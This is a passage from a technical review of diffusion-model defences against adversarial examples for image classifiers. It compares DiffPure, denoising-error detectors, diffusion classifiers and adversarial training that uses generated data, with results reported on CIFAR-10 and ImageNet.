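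Recent work has not restored confidence in DiffPure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) still cites about 46.84% as the estimate of its robust accuracy, and *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the attacks of 2023 were insufficient. The worst result comes from DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which a denoiser tends not to remove. In tests reported by *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes, so this result is not for the 8/255 limit. *TARO* reports much better results for its own purifier, but DiffPure's first paper also reported much better results than later tests found.

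### The denoising error as a detector

A defender could also reject images whose denoising error is too high. Chen and colleagues tested the diffusion ELBO as a score for detecting unfamiliar images, using clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. It separated images with Gaussian noise or blur from clean ones but did poorly on fog and frost, as did the model's likelihood. Fog lowers contrast, so this failure resembles the misranking by VAEs and Glow.

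That experiment included no adversarial examples and reported no false positive rate, so it is weak evidence of how a working detector would perform. More encouragingly, on images attacked to fool the diffusion classifier, the trained model's denoising error was much larger than the ideal model's, which suggests that standard attacks have a detectable effect. But an attacker can differentiate the denoising error and lower it. LaRE², the detector of AI-generated images described earlier, relies on a similar error and failed under adaptive attack. There is no reason to expect a diffusion detector of adversarial examples to do better until someone tests one against an adaptive attack at a fixed false positive rate.

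### Against adversarial training in 2026

Diffusion models have improved robustness most reliably by supplying training data. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) train classifiers on adversarial examples made from real and generated images, and push the classifiers' internal features towards those of a diffusion model. Trained with 50 million generated images, their best CIFAR-10 network has 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, their most robust network has 76.30% clean accuracy and 56.42% under attack. The diffusion model is used only during training, so classifying an image takes a single pass through an ordinary network.

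On CIFAR-10, DiffPure, at about 45%, is some 27 points behind the deterministic network. The diffusion classifier, at 75.67%, is nominally ahead by nearly 4 points, but it was tested on 512 images with an approximate gradient, whereas attackers can differentiate the deterministic network exactly. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time because adaptive attacks often break them.

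Using a diffusion model's features without adversarial training takes less compute but gives less robustness. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on frozen features, and the best one scored 56% under AutoAttack. The same classifier scored 39% under a 20-step PGD attack and 44% under APGD, one of AutoAttack's components. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as any of its components does, so the 56% is almost certainly too high. Huang and colleagues report that robust accuracy drops substantially once the attacker averages over the noise.

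The strongest argument for the diffusion classifier is that it can be built without knowing the attack in advance. Chen and colleagues also tested it against StAdv, which warps the image slightly instead of changing pixel values individually. Under this attack, a network adversarially trained against 8/255 perturbations had 2.93% accuracy, compared with 89.45% for the diffusion classifier. A weak attack alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large, and for a defender who can't predict the attack, it may matter more than a 4-point difference in accuracy at 8/255.
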